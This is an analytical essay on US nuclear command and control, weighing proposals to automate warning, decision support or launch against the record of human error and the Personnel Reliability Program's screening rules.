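# Personnel reliability in nuclear command and control, and whether it justifies automating decisions

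## How a nuclear launch decision is made, and where people and machines act

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network of people, sensors, computers, procedures and links that warns a nuclear-armed state of an attack and carries its leader's orders to its forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) gives an estimate of about 250 separate systems in the American network, on the ground, in aircraft and in space. People staff almost every part of it. They watch the sensors, advise the president, guard and maintain the weapons, and would turn the launch keys.

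Some people with nuclear duties have used drugs, cheated on tests, mishandled warheads and misread warnings. The US Defense Department screens and monitors people in these jobs through its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). Some strategists argue that machines should take over parts of the work because people fail at it or are too slow. To judge that argument, we need to know what the work involves.

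In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the law does not require the president to consult anyone first. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) follows the political scientist Peter Feaver in distinguishing two cases. In the first, the military wakes the president because sensors have reported an attack. In the second, the president wakes the military because he or she wants to use nuclear weapons without such a warning. Cold War planners built the system for the first case, specifically a surprise Soviet attack, which allows the least time for a decision.

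### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), a timeline by the nuclear command specialist Bruce Blair, sets out the American response to a missile fired from Russia.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the missile's hot exhaust and send the data to warning teams |
| 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a threat to North America |
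| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight |
| 10–17 | The president hears updates and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president gives an order and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command center formats and transmits the order |
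| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, target and unlock the missiles, and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on American soil |

The satellites carry infrared sensors, and ground stations pass their data to North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, which the United States runs jointly with Canada; Strategic Command in Nebraska, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Sensor failures can cause a false alarm, which is a warning of attack when there is none, or a missed attack, which is a real attack that nobody detects or answers. Blair expects stealthy cruise missiles launched from submarines off the American coast to escape detection for their whole flight.

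The main technical check against false alarms is "dual phenomenology". Two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar, must both show a threat before analysts treat it as viable. A fault in one kind of sensor should therefore not be mistaken for an attack. But the check takes time. In Blair's timeline, radar data arrive only after the president's briefing has begun, and Knight-Boyle notes that a president could decide to launch before the ground systems have provided any data.

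The warning officers also weigh the data against the international situation and whatever intelligence they have. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that more senior people normally join the conference as concern deepens. In a massive surprise attack, the officer in charge at the Pentagon center would probably bring in the president at once. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, reports that much of this conferring never involves the president. If advisers conclude that the warning was false, they can end the conference without him.

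Once on the line, the president mostly chooses among strikes that planners prepared long before and lawyers reviewed. A military aide carries these options in a briefcase called the "football". Strategic Command can design a new strike during a crisis, but only a small one in the time available. The president can also choose to wait. Advisers can advise or object if they are on the call. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair 2018) reports exercises and real incidents in which none of the key advisers joined in time, leaving the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

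To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card, the "biscuit". The code identifies the speaker to the command center as the president but does not launch anything. Staff there turn the decision into an emergency action message of about 150 characters, which contains the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the authentication codes with a sealed card from their own safe. Land-based missiles could launch two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15. Lewis's *Reframing the Nuclear De-Alerting Debate* gives two and twelve minutes. Nobody can recall or disarm a missile after launch.

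### How binding the clock is

In Blair's table, the president has about seven minutes to deliberate. Missiles launched from a submarine close to the coast would arrive in about 15 minutes, which would leave less time. Blair writes that in some situations the briefing may last only 30 seconds and the president may have six minutes or less to decide.

Specialists disagree about how strongly this timetable pushes officials toward launch. Blair (2007) called much of the American and Russian process "quasi-automatic" and likened it to "going to war by checklist". Chambers and colleagues instead describe officials going back and forth between assessing the situation and developing options, with launch possible but not the default. They point out that successive administrations have had a policy of not relying on launch before impact, and that submarines on patrol would survive an attack and could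 retaliate later. In their view, only a massive strike on the silos would create strong pressure to launch within minutes, and they think such a strike is extremely unlikely.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Chambers and colleagues describe policy and the options formally open to a president, whereas Blair describes what crews and commanders rehearse. In *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, Davis (2019), a former senior Pentagon official, argues that policy and practice diverged during the Cold War, when launch under attack was the operational default whatever policymakers intended. Nobody has watched the system respond to a real attack, so the evidence for both accounts comes from documents, exercises and officials' recollections. Seven minutes is best read as a planning figure for the worst case, not for every decision about nuclear weapons.

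The time pressure of an incoming attack certainly does not apply when the president initiates the launch. The order would go through the same command center, but the officers there could ask questions and convene advisers. They also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order. Blair doubts that this would work in practice, because the order normally goes straight from the Pentagon to the firing crews, and a countermanding message from Strategic Command would almost certainly arrive too late.

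### Two people and a code

Further down the chain, two safeguards are meant to stop one person from acting alone. The two-person rule requires at least two qualified people to act together in any critical nuclear task. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, the rule covers all authorized access to a weapon. Both people must have passed reliability screening and must know the task well enough to notice if the other does it wrong. Engineers sometimes built the rule into the hardware. The two launch switches for the Titan II, a retired American missile, were too far apart for one person to operate both (Wellerstein, 2018, *Two-man rule*).

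Two people can still conspire, or a stranger can overpower them, so nuclear weapons also have coded locks. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, recounts that before such locks existed, American visitors to allied airfields in Germany and Turkey found loaded aircraft with foreign pilots in the cockpit. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When asked, the sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the plane took off without permission. A permissive action link replaces the sentry's judgment with a lock inside the warhead that blocks arming until someone enters the right code. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes two similar systems. The Code Enable System controls the arming circuits of bombs and cruise missiles, and the Positive Enable System requires a code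 before an intercontinental missile can launch. Crews do not hold these codes in peacetime but receive them with the order to use the weapons.

Modern American warheads also contain a switch that opens only in response to a unique pattern of electrical pulses. Designers are not allowed to store that pattern in the weapon, so a person has to enter it. A separate switch depends on a machine's reading of the warhead's trajectory.

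### Positive and negative control

The Defense Department's standard is that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and never otherwise. Positive control is assurance that weapons will be used when properly ordered, and negative control is assurance that they will not be used without such an order. Some measures strengthen both, but strengthening one often weakens the other.

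Five two-officer crews in underground posts control a squadron of 50 land-based missiles. A launch needs "votes" from two crews, and a crew votes when both its officers turn their keys together. One rogue crew therefore cannot launch the missiles. It would also lack the enabling code, and the other crews can see what it is doing and inhibit the launch sequence. This power to inhibit strengthens negative control, but participants at the AAAS and Union of Concerned Scientists' *Workshop on U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety and Security* (2013) observed that a crew bent on sabotage could use it to delay a valid launch for some time.

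The number of votes required involves the same trade-off. Knight-Boyle points out that the missiles would launch even if six of the ten officers refused, which is true if the six make up three whole crews. If four officers refused, one in each of four crews, only one vote would remain and the launch would fail. If the Air Force required all five votes, an unauthorized launch would need ten conspirators, but any single officer could stop an authorized one.

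At the top of the chain of command, this trade-off is a political dispute. *Should Presidential Command over Nuclear Launch Have Limitations?*, an essay from a 2019 roundtable, opposes requiring congressional or legal approval, arguing that the delay would weaken deterrence. Presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. This helped positive control if an attack killed the president, but it put the decision in more hands, and the United States scaled back the practice at the end of the Cold War.

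Among other nuclear states, Russia has the arrangements closest to the American ones. Its forces are ready to launch on warning, and its president faces similar missile flight times. Russia also inherited Perimeter, a Soviet system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack cut off the leadership in Moscow. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Blair said the leaders of Russia, North Korea and India hold the same kind of personal authority as the American president. NATO divides control over American weapons assigned to allied forces. The American unit guarding a weapon hands it over only after valid orders arrive through both the alliance's chain of command and the American one. Much less is public about China's arrangements.

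### Five jobs for a machine

"Automating nuclear command" can mean having a machine detect an attack, assess whether it is real, recommend a response, transmit the order, or launch the weapons. The president's decision comes between the recommendation and the transmission of the order.

Machines already do most of the sensing. Satellites detect a missile's exhaust, and computers process the signal. People and machines share the assessment. Computers predict where the missiles will land, and human analysts judge whether the warning makes sense, as Stanislav Petrov did when he doubted a Soviet warning in 1983. Assessment is becoming more automated. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software, in development for the US Space Force in 2024, that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation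 Unit has since announced plans for tools that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss.

Recommending what to do has been mostly human work. In 2019, Chambers and colleagues found that in the most urgent cases the president would be briefed by voice or video call, without the visual aids that officials use for hurricanes. They also found that the Air Force was leading development of a decision-support tool. *'Skynet' Revisited* (Klare, 2020) described algorithms that assess an enemy's intentions and propose countermoves as "still in their infancy". However, planners have already done much of the thinking before a crisis by preparing a menu of strikes for the president, based on situations they could foresee.

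The launch message travels over electronic links in seconds, but people compose it at one end and check its codes at the other. Launch crews then enter the plan's number into a computer that assigns the targets, and turn their keys. Everything after that is automatic, including the timed sequence in which the missiles leave their silos.

Decision support systems gather information, filter it or recommend actions, but leave the choice to a person. An automated launch system, once switched on, can order or carry out nuclear use without a further human decision. A machine that only transmits a president's order to the silos faster belongs to neither category. A good argument for one of these three kinds of automation does not by itself justify the others.

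### Four ways to be unreliable

"Unreliable" can refer to misconduct or incapacity. Misconduct means knowingly breaking a rule, such as by taking drugs while assigned to nuclear duty. Incapacity means that a person cannot do the job because of illness, injury, drink, exhaustion or absence, and it may be nobody's fault. After the attempt on Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, the president was separated from the military aide, and the FBI later recovered the card with the codes from a hospital trash can.

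Honest error is a separate problem, because healthy, conscientious people make mistakes too. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. Screening for drug use or illness would not have prevented that, but a second person checking the message might have, as might a machine that kept exercise messages separate from live ones.

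The remaining failing is refusal of a valid order, though whether it is a failing depends on what prompted the order. An officer who will not turn the key defeats positive control if an attack is real and the president has lawfully decided to respond, but may be the last remaining safeguard if the president has acted on a false alarm. Negative control does not help with a false alarm, because the order is formally proper and every code will match. The crew cannot tell from the message which case it is in. The codes come from the command center, not from the president, and the crew assumes that the president gave the order. The codes also do not show whether the warning behind the order was true.

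## The argument for automating, and what it has to show

Advocates of automating more of nuclear command make four different claims: that people are too slow for modern weapons, that people are unreliable, that software could give people better warning, and that an automatic response would make a nuclear threat more believable. These claims support building different systems. For example, a tool that makes radar data clearer does not stop a launch officer from refusing an order, and a system that retaliates automatically does not address drug use among guards.

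### Too little time

The best-known proposal is *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* by Lowther and McGiffin (2019), who taught nuclear strategy to the US military. They argued that new weapons are shrinking the time a president has to detect an attack, choose a response and get the order out, which they call "attack-time compression". Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach the United States, and missiles cut that to half an hour or less. An engineer they quote thought a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power at around five times the speed of sound, might strike six minutes after launch. In Blair's timeline, the president's briefing begins later than that.

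They proposed that the president choose responses before any attack. Artificial intelligence would then detect an attack, select the response that fits and direct the forces. They said this system would differ from Perimeter, the Soviet retaliation system, by basing its choice on its own assessment of the incoming strike.

The 2019 essay is more tentative than its title. It offers three alternatives to automation: forces that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate, a policy of striking first on intelligence of an imminent attack, and missiles placed close enough to adversaries to frighten them into arms control. The essay also calls artificial intelligence "no panacea" and suggests that it might relieve the time pressure only slightly. One difficulty is that nobody can practice a nuclear war over and over, which is how a program can master the board game Go.

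Lowther and McGiffin (2024) made a bolder case in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* and proposed a design. In peacetime, a newly elected president would work through possible first strikes with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would provide decision support by processing warning data faster and showing the president the option closest to the earlier choice. In automatic mode, it would carry out an automated launch by matching the strike to the closest stored response and authorizing it. They maintain that artificial intelligence would have no decision-making authority, because the president would already have made the choices.

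That is only partly right, because a president who picks a response to a strike on the missile silos has decided what to do if the strike happens. In automatic mode, software would determine whether it has happened, and a false alarm is a mistake about that.

As a safeguard, the 2024 design would require several algorithms of different designs to agree before any finding moved forward, and a disagreement would bring in a person. This works if the algorithms have different flaws and do not all receive the same bad data. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a false alarm in November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an American warning computer. A realistic training tape contains everything the sensors would report in a real attack, so Lin thinks a system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have mistaken it for one. Several algorithms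 reading the same tape would probably have agreed. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one fault defeats several supposedly separate safeguards at once.

The most detailed reply to the 2019 proposal, *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), disputes its premise by examining the new Russian weapons one at a time. The Avangard glide vehicle is slower over a long flight than an ordinary ballistic missile, so it gives leaders more warning, although they would know less about where it will land. The Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports and coastal cities but not Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington are a real danger, but they have been one for decades. O'Brien sees the new weapons as a way to get past American missile defenses, which is also how Vladimir Putin has described them.

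O'Brien also doubted that an automated system could cope with the data it would receive. Before a war, an adversary has reason to feed false information to American sensors. Once fighting starts, the sensors and communication links are targets. Unlike a Go player, who can see every piece on the board, a system in a nuclear crisis would have to work out whether a silent radar had broken down, been jammed or been destroyed. He asked how a system designed to tolerate lost data would solve the problem any better than the people it replaced. He preferred cheaper ways to protect command, such as mobile command posts and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in flight.

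Lowther (2019), in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications*, answered the critics by restating that time was the "fundamental premise". He feared that both the peacetime network and the smaller one built to survive an attack could fail before a president had given an order. The argument about speed depends on whether orders can still reach the submarines after an attack. If they can, a president can wait, and a few lost minutes matter much less. Otherwise, the president may have only the minutes before impact to give an order.

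The argument is therefore strongest for a short-range surprise strike on Washington and the command network. Even then, faster software helps only if something detects the missile. Lowther and McGiffin cite stealthy cruise missiles as a reason for automating, but their system could not respond to an undetected missile until it exploded.

*Bad Idea*, a reply published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concedes more to the proposal. It accepts that the diagnosis may be correct but rejects the remedy, because people checked the machines' warnings in past false alarms. It also cites a test in which Amazon's face-recognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with police mugshots. Amazon objected that the testers had used the default confidence threshold of 80 percent, not the 95 percent it recommended for police work. Neither of Lowther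 and McGiffin's essays gives an acceptable threshold for nuclear weapons. Software has improved so much since 2019 that the face-recognition test is weak evidence about current systems, but anyone who built an automatic mode would still have to choose a threshold.

### Fallible people

Only a few sentences in this debate address human frailty. In his reply, Lowther complained that skeptics expect artificial intelligence to be perfect before it replaces people, although people make mistakes because of stress, groupthink and bias. The 2024 essay adds that presidents do not take part in nuclear exercises, so a president would have to make the decision without practice. Horowitz (2026) observes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might improve performance by reducing reliance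 on such people.

None of these arguments relies on misconduct by nuclear personnel. Lowther and McGiffin argue from time pressure and do not cite drug use, cheating or mishandled warheads. They worry most about the performance of the president, whom the Personnel Reliability Program does not cover. Horowitz writes about warfare in general. Lin discusses the program, but wants machines to support it rather than replace the people it screens. Software could flag worrying new information about certified staff for a human reviewer and help confirm the identity of anyone seeking access to a weapon, for instance by the way they walk.

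Anyone who wants to justify automation by personnel failings therefore has to piece the argument together. A strong version would start from weaknesses that people have shown and software lacks. Software does not drink, sleep or take drugs, and it has no reason to cheat on a proficiency test. It performs a routine check the same way at the end of a long shift as at the beginning. It also does not refuse a valid order, which removes one threat to positive control. Each task given to a machine is then one fewer in which those weaknesses can matter.

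A government may also doubt its officers' loyalty, even if they are competent and sober. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, suggest that a government afraid of a coup might automate its nuclear forces so that a few trusted agents could control them. Outsiders might not welcome this, since an officer disloyal to a reckless leader may be the person who prevents a launch.

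Lowther is right that the fair standard is human performance, not perfection. But he also credits the absence of a nuclear catastrophe to "a layered approach to security" rather than to flawless individuals. An officer on duty has a partner, a second type of sensor and a commander who can question the report. An advocate of automation would have to show that a machine outperforms that whole arrangement, not just one exhausted officer working alone.

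### Better warning for the people who decide

A more modest argument is that people should keep the decision and use software to help them make it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation has made airliners and nuclear power plants safer. They argue that, used properly, it could also make nuclear operations more reliable, reduce accidents and give leaders more time in a crisis. Like Lowther and McGiffin, they want to save minutes, but they would give the president that time to decide.

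Horowitz explains that software might help by detecting a launch sooner. Officials would then have longer to consider what it means and be less likely to make snap judgments, which could reduce the pressure to respond to a false warning.

Failures to connect information are perhaps the best evidence that people need such help. O'Brien, who opposes automated launch, gives an example from 1962. American intelligence photographed a Soviet cargo ship, the *Aleksandrovsk*, loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later photographed it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the missile crisis was over. Meanwhile, American leaders had been planning to bomb and invade the island without knowing what that evidence implied. The analysts missed the connection because they had more material than they could sort, a task computers do well,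 and not because they were drunk or disloyal.

It is less certain how well software would recognize an attack. Horowitz and colleagues distinguish older systems, which follow rules written by people, from machine-learning systems, which find patterns in data. Rule-based systems can be very dependable in predictable conditions but do badly in situations the rules do not cover. An adversary may be able to fool machine-learning systems with specially designed inputs or corrupt their training data. In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues judged machine learning too immature to run high-risk nuclear tasks without human control. The technology has advanced a great deal since then, but real nuclear attacks remain rare, so Horowitz expects developers to train warning software on simulations. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* likewise notes that there are no data from fighting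 a nuclear war.

Lowther and McGiffin partly answer this in their 2024 essay, arguing that the existing warning network already collects plenty of data for training algorithms on narrow tasks. This is plausible for recognizing rocket exhaust, since countries launch rockets often. But the data do not help much in distinguishing the start of a war from an exercise, a test or an equipment fault. For that, an analyst may need to look beyond the sensors, as with the training tape in 1979.

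Horowitz also warns that trust in a new technology rarely matches its performance. At first, users expect too much of it and stop looking for errors. Later, they may trust it less than its performance warrants. Over-trust is especially dangerous in a warning center because of automation bias, the tendency to overlook contrary evidence when an automated system gives advice or fails to flag a problem. An officer with this bias might pass on a false warning like the one Petrov questioned. Horowitz admits that there is not yet enough evidence to tell whether artificial intelligence will make nuclear crises safer or more dangerous.

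Lin offers a way to sort the uses that make sense from those that do not. An application is less risky if:

- mistakes would have minor consequences;
- companies are already developing something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- someone can check the output against a known truth;
- the rest of the system can carry on without it;
- there is a way to limit the damage if it fails.

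The more of these conditions an application meets, the stronger the case for automating it, though Lin does not turn them into a score. Predicting which missile parts will wear out meets most of them, as does flagging a staff member's record for a supervisor, who can take days to investigate. The case is weaker for early warning, where the stakes are enormous, there are only a few minutes for review, and the only conclusive test of a warning is whether the warheads arrive. It is weakest for an automatic launch system, because nobody can recall a missile.

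Lin also writes that no serious proposal exists for a computer to make the launch decision. Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode looks like one, unless people who choose a response in advance count as having made the decision. It can also be unclear how much a person decides when that person gives the order. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with satellite data and ends with a confident recommendation to the president, who would still give the order but would know only what the software had reported about the attack. Anthony Cotton, the general who led Strategic Command in 2024, told a conference that artificial intelligence would improve nuclear decision-making but must never make the decisions, TechSpot reported. Lin's example formally meets Cotton's condition, though it leaves the president very little to decide.

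### Threats that a leader cannot take back

The remaining argument treats the absence of human judgment as an advantage. A country that uses nuclear weapons against a nuclear-armed enemy risks its own destruction, so the enemy may suspect that the country's threats are a bluff. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such confrontations to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it. An automatic launch system might make a nuclear threat believable in the same way. An article in War on the Rocks describes Schelling's version, a "little black box" whose automatic response would give an enemy less reason to test its owner's resolve.

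The 2024 dead-hand essay relies on this logic too. In a crisis, the president would switch the system to automatic and tell the adversary. The purpose is defensive, to deter a strike on the United States. In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz used three survey experiments in Britain to test whether an aggressor could use the same device to keep others from intervening.

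Participants read a scenario set in 2030. The war in Ukraine has ended, and Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to help defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision to launch. In the other, Russian artificial intelligence will launch automatically if early-warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order, and in the automated version the system has been switched on.

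The researchers then asked participants how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, to measure the threat's credibility. They measured its effectiveness by asking whether participants would still support Britain joining the strikes. They also asked how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO held back.

The researchers first surveyed 800 members of the public in September 2023. They surveyed about 1,060 people in February 2024, after removing a sentence stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision, along with its counterpart in the other version. They suspected that this stark wording had made an effect easier to find. In October 2024, they surveyed 117 Members of Parliament using the milder wording. Because there were so few MPs, each answered questions about both versions, in random order.

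| Effect of automating the threat | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO strikes | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) |
| Support for joining the strikes | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of accidental use | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

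In the first public sample, 20 percent strongly opposed joining the strikes when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. But support for the strikes still ranged from 42 to 47 percent across versions. Automation did not significantly change how threatening people found Russia, or their views on military spending and nuclear disarmament. Schwartz and Horowitz think this is because any explicit nuclear threat had already pushed those answers close to their limits.

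The results differed across the samples. The theory was that automation makes a threat more credible and that people back down because they believe it. Only the first public sample showed both effects. The second found the threat more credible but was not clearly more willing to back down. The MPs were more willing to back down but did not find the threat more credible, so something other than the predicted mechanism must have moved them. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to cite as an excuse for retreat. Both explanations are reasonable, but the experiment tested neither. The introduction to *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), their article for policy readers, reports that automated threats were more credible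 and made respondents more willing to back down, without distinguishing between the samples.

The effect on MPs was also small by one measure. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the study, reports that automation moved their average opposition to the strikes by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Making the nuclear threat explicit, after a vague warning that did not mention nuclear weapons, had moved it by 0.39 points. A leader who wants to frighten a parliament may get most of the benefit from an explicit nuclear threat, without automation.

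The experiments have other limits. Participants knew that the automated system existed and was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing about that as well. They were also answering a questionnaire rather than voting under threat of attack. And because the scenario involved Russian aggression, the results cannot show that an American dead hand would deter a first strike. The experiments do support a narrower worry, that an aggressive government might see some advantage in automating. Schwartz and Horowitz take that worry seriously and say that states should not build such systems.

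Members of the public thought an automated system more likely to launch by mistake, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could itself make them back down. If so, the threat works because people consider the machine unreliable, which makes this argument hard to combine with the one about unreliable people. The public's fear is not evidence of how often such a machine would actually fail, and the MPs, who did not share it, had no better evidence.

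Advocates worried about personnel see an officer who might not turn the key as a defect in the system, while advocates of credible threats see any human capacity to hold back as a defect, including the leader's. Automation makes the threat more believable because a computer "is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal", as the political scientist Dan Reiter writes in a passage quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz.

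### What the argument from human frailty must establish

Evidence that people with nuclear duties misbehave or make mistakes does not by itself justify automation. It has to meet three conditions.

Human failure supports automating a step only if the failure occurs at that step. Cheating on tests by launch officers may be a reason to change their training or automate some of their tasks, but software that assesses satellite warnings would not fix the problem. Similarly, a guard's drug use has little bearing on whether a president should choose a response in advance. This condition matters less for the argument about speed, which can succeed even if everyone involved is sober, competent and honest.

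At the step being automated, the machine must fail less than people do. The comparison has to include both false alarms and missed attacks, because a designer can nearly always reduce one by accepting more of the other. It should cover unfamiliar situations and deliberate deception as well as routine work. The people in the comparison should be working with their usual partners and checks.

The machine must also not add a worse failure elsewhere. Automation moves some of the work to programmers, maintainers and data suppliers, who can also be careless or disloyal. A software fault could affect every site that runs the same program, whereas one officer's lapse usually affects one post. A machine that carries out every valid order will also carry out one based on a false alarm.

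## Screening programmes and what their records measure

The most complete statistics on unreliability among people with nuclear duties come from the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). They record how many people the US military removed from those duties in a year and why. How well they measure human failure depends on how commanders decide to remove someone and on whom the counts leave out.

### Who the program covers

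The Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015, last amended in 2022) sets the programme's rules. Each service adds its own procedures, such as those in the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024).

The program covers military personnel, civilians and contractors who have access to nuclear weapons, to nuclear material such as plutonium, or to the equipment and codes used to command the weapons. Having access means having an opportunity to tamper with any of these. Neither a cook on a nuclear base nor a visitor watched by certified staff who would recognize an unauthorized action has access in this sense.

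The manual divides the jobs into two levels. "Critical" positions mostly combine access with technical knowledge, and include missile crews, bomber pilots, submarine commanders, warhead technicians and people who handle launch codes. "Controlled" positions involve access without that knowledge, such as driving a vehicle that carries a weapon or lifting the weapon with a crane. Guards usually hold controlled positions, but the Air Force has a separate program for its own guards, with equivalent standards but different paperwork. ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025) describes a closely related program at the Energy Department, the Human Reliability Program.

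The manual's examples of covered positions do not include the analysts who judge satellite warnings. Some of these analysts may fall under a general entry for people who could impair parts of the command system that have almost no backup. Either way, the program assesses whether people are fit for duty, so its records are a poor guide to how often a fit analyst misreads a warning.

### From first interview to removal

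A certifying official, normally the unit's commander, decides whether each candidate is reliable enough. Investigators check the candidate's background to the standard for a Top Secret clearance if the position is critical, or a Secret clearance if it is controlled. Medical staff review the candidate's health records. The commander reads the personnel file and interviews the candidate, who also takes a drug test. People in some command and control positions also face random polygraph tests. If a critical position must be filled before the background investigation is complete, the commander can grant an interim certification, but two people with interim certifications may not form a two-person team.

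Evaluation continues as long as someone holds the job. Commanders must observe their people frequently, and everyone in the program must report their own problems and those of their colleagues. In the Air Force, failing to report a problem can count against a person. Airmen take a drug test every calendar year and must disclose medical or mental health treatment, even if they get it off base. Medical staff must tell the commander immediately about any prescription, such as a sedative, that could impair someone's decision-making. Airmen who have spent more than 60 days where nobody could evaluate them go through a records check and an interview before returning to nuclear duty.

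When a doubt arises, the commander can suspend the person for up to three months, and can extend this to a year in total. Suspected suicidal behavior always leads to suspension until a mental health assessment is complete. The commander can end a suspension as soon as the problem is resolved. Someone who takes strong painkillers after an operation might therefore miss several weeks of nuclear duty without being counted as decertified.

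Decertification is for people who no longer meet the standards. A more senior "reviewing official" must approve it, and it stays on the person's record. The commander must decertify people for some findings, including drug trafficking, severe addiction, any past use of a drug that can cause flashbacks, and the loss of a security clearance. Most cases call for judgment. A commander looking at someone's debts, for example, should consider whether they came from gambling or a medical emergency, and whether the person is trying to repay them. Officially, decertification is not a punishment and does not mean the person is unfit for other work.

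A decertified person can apply for reinstatement if the reason for removal no longer exists. The head of the service or defense agency, or a delegate, makes the decision, and the person must repeat the initial screening. Someone removed because of an alcohol use disorder must first complete intensive treatment, a year of aftercare and a psychological evaluation.

### What changed after 2014

The Air Force rewrote its rules in February 2014, partly because the program had become a burden. Garrett Harencak, the general who oversaw nuclear matters on the Air Staff, had called it "overly bureaucratic", and explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Healthy Crew* that units anxious to pass inspections had kept adding layers of oversight. *Personnel Reliability Program Reworked*, in the same magazine, cites an internal assessment which found that the program covered 12,000 airmen in 2012 and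 took nearly 38,000 hours of administrative work at the bases, or about three hours per person. The rewrite removed requirements that individual bases had added and clarified the physical, emotional and mental standards. Those standards still applied both on and off duty, as a nuclear operations official restated in the service's announcement, *AF improves its personnel reliability program* (Colón-Francia and Fortner, 2014).

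The Defense Department's 2015 manual forbids the services from adding their own requirements, but allows them to write separate reliability rules for guards, as the Air Force has done. The Department of the Navy's *SECNAVINST 5510.35C* (2016) abolished "temporary decertification" and changed the timetable for suspensions. As a result, a removal that the Navy once called a temporary decertification may now be a suspension, and Air Force totals for the PRP now exclude its security forces. Comparing current removal rates with older ones could therefore be misleading, even if the current rates were public.

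### The president

The program covers the people who would carry out a launch order but not the president, who would give it. No commander can make the president take a drug test, disclose a new prescription or step aside during a bereavement. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force officer training for missile duty, asked how he could know a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

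The program considers a crew reliable if it carries out a valid order, whatever the condition of the person who gave it, so better screening of crews would not have answered Hering's question. The Constitution's 25th Amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet transfer the president's powers, but they could hardly recognize the problem and agree to act in the few minutes available during an attack. Automating the crew's work would not provide a timely check on the president's condition either.

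### Screening in other countries

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) collected public information on how other nuclear states screened personnel at the end of the Cold War. France came closest to the American approach. It gave nuclear personnel a security investigation, a physical examination and a written psychological test, and re-examined them twice a year. Britain relied on the normal checks for military service, although in 1986 its army began testing soldiers suspected of drug use.

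The Soviet military chose recruits with "sound" political backgrounds for its missile forces and gave most of the sensitive posts to ethnic Russians. No written guidelines were available, so Abrams could say only that the Soviet Union probably had something like the PRP. China also looked for political loyalty and preferred rural recruits for less technical jobs because it considered them more orthodox. Its main protection against an unauthorized launch was that it did not keep warheads on its missiles, and a crew would have needed two hours to prepare one for launch.

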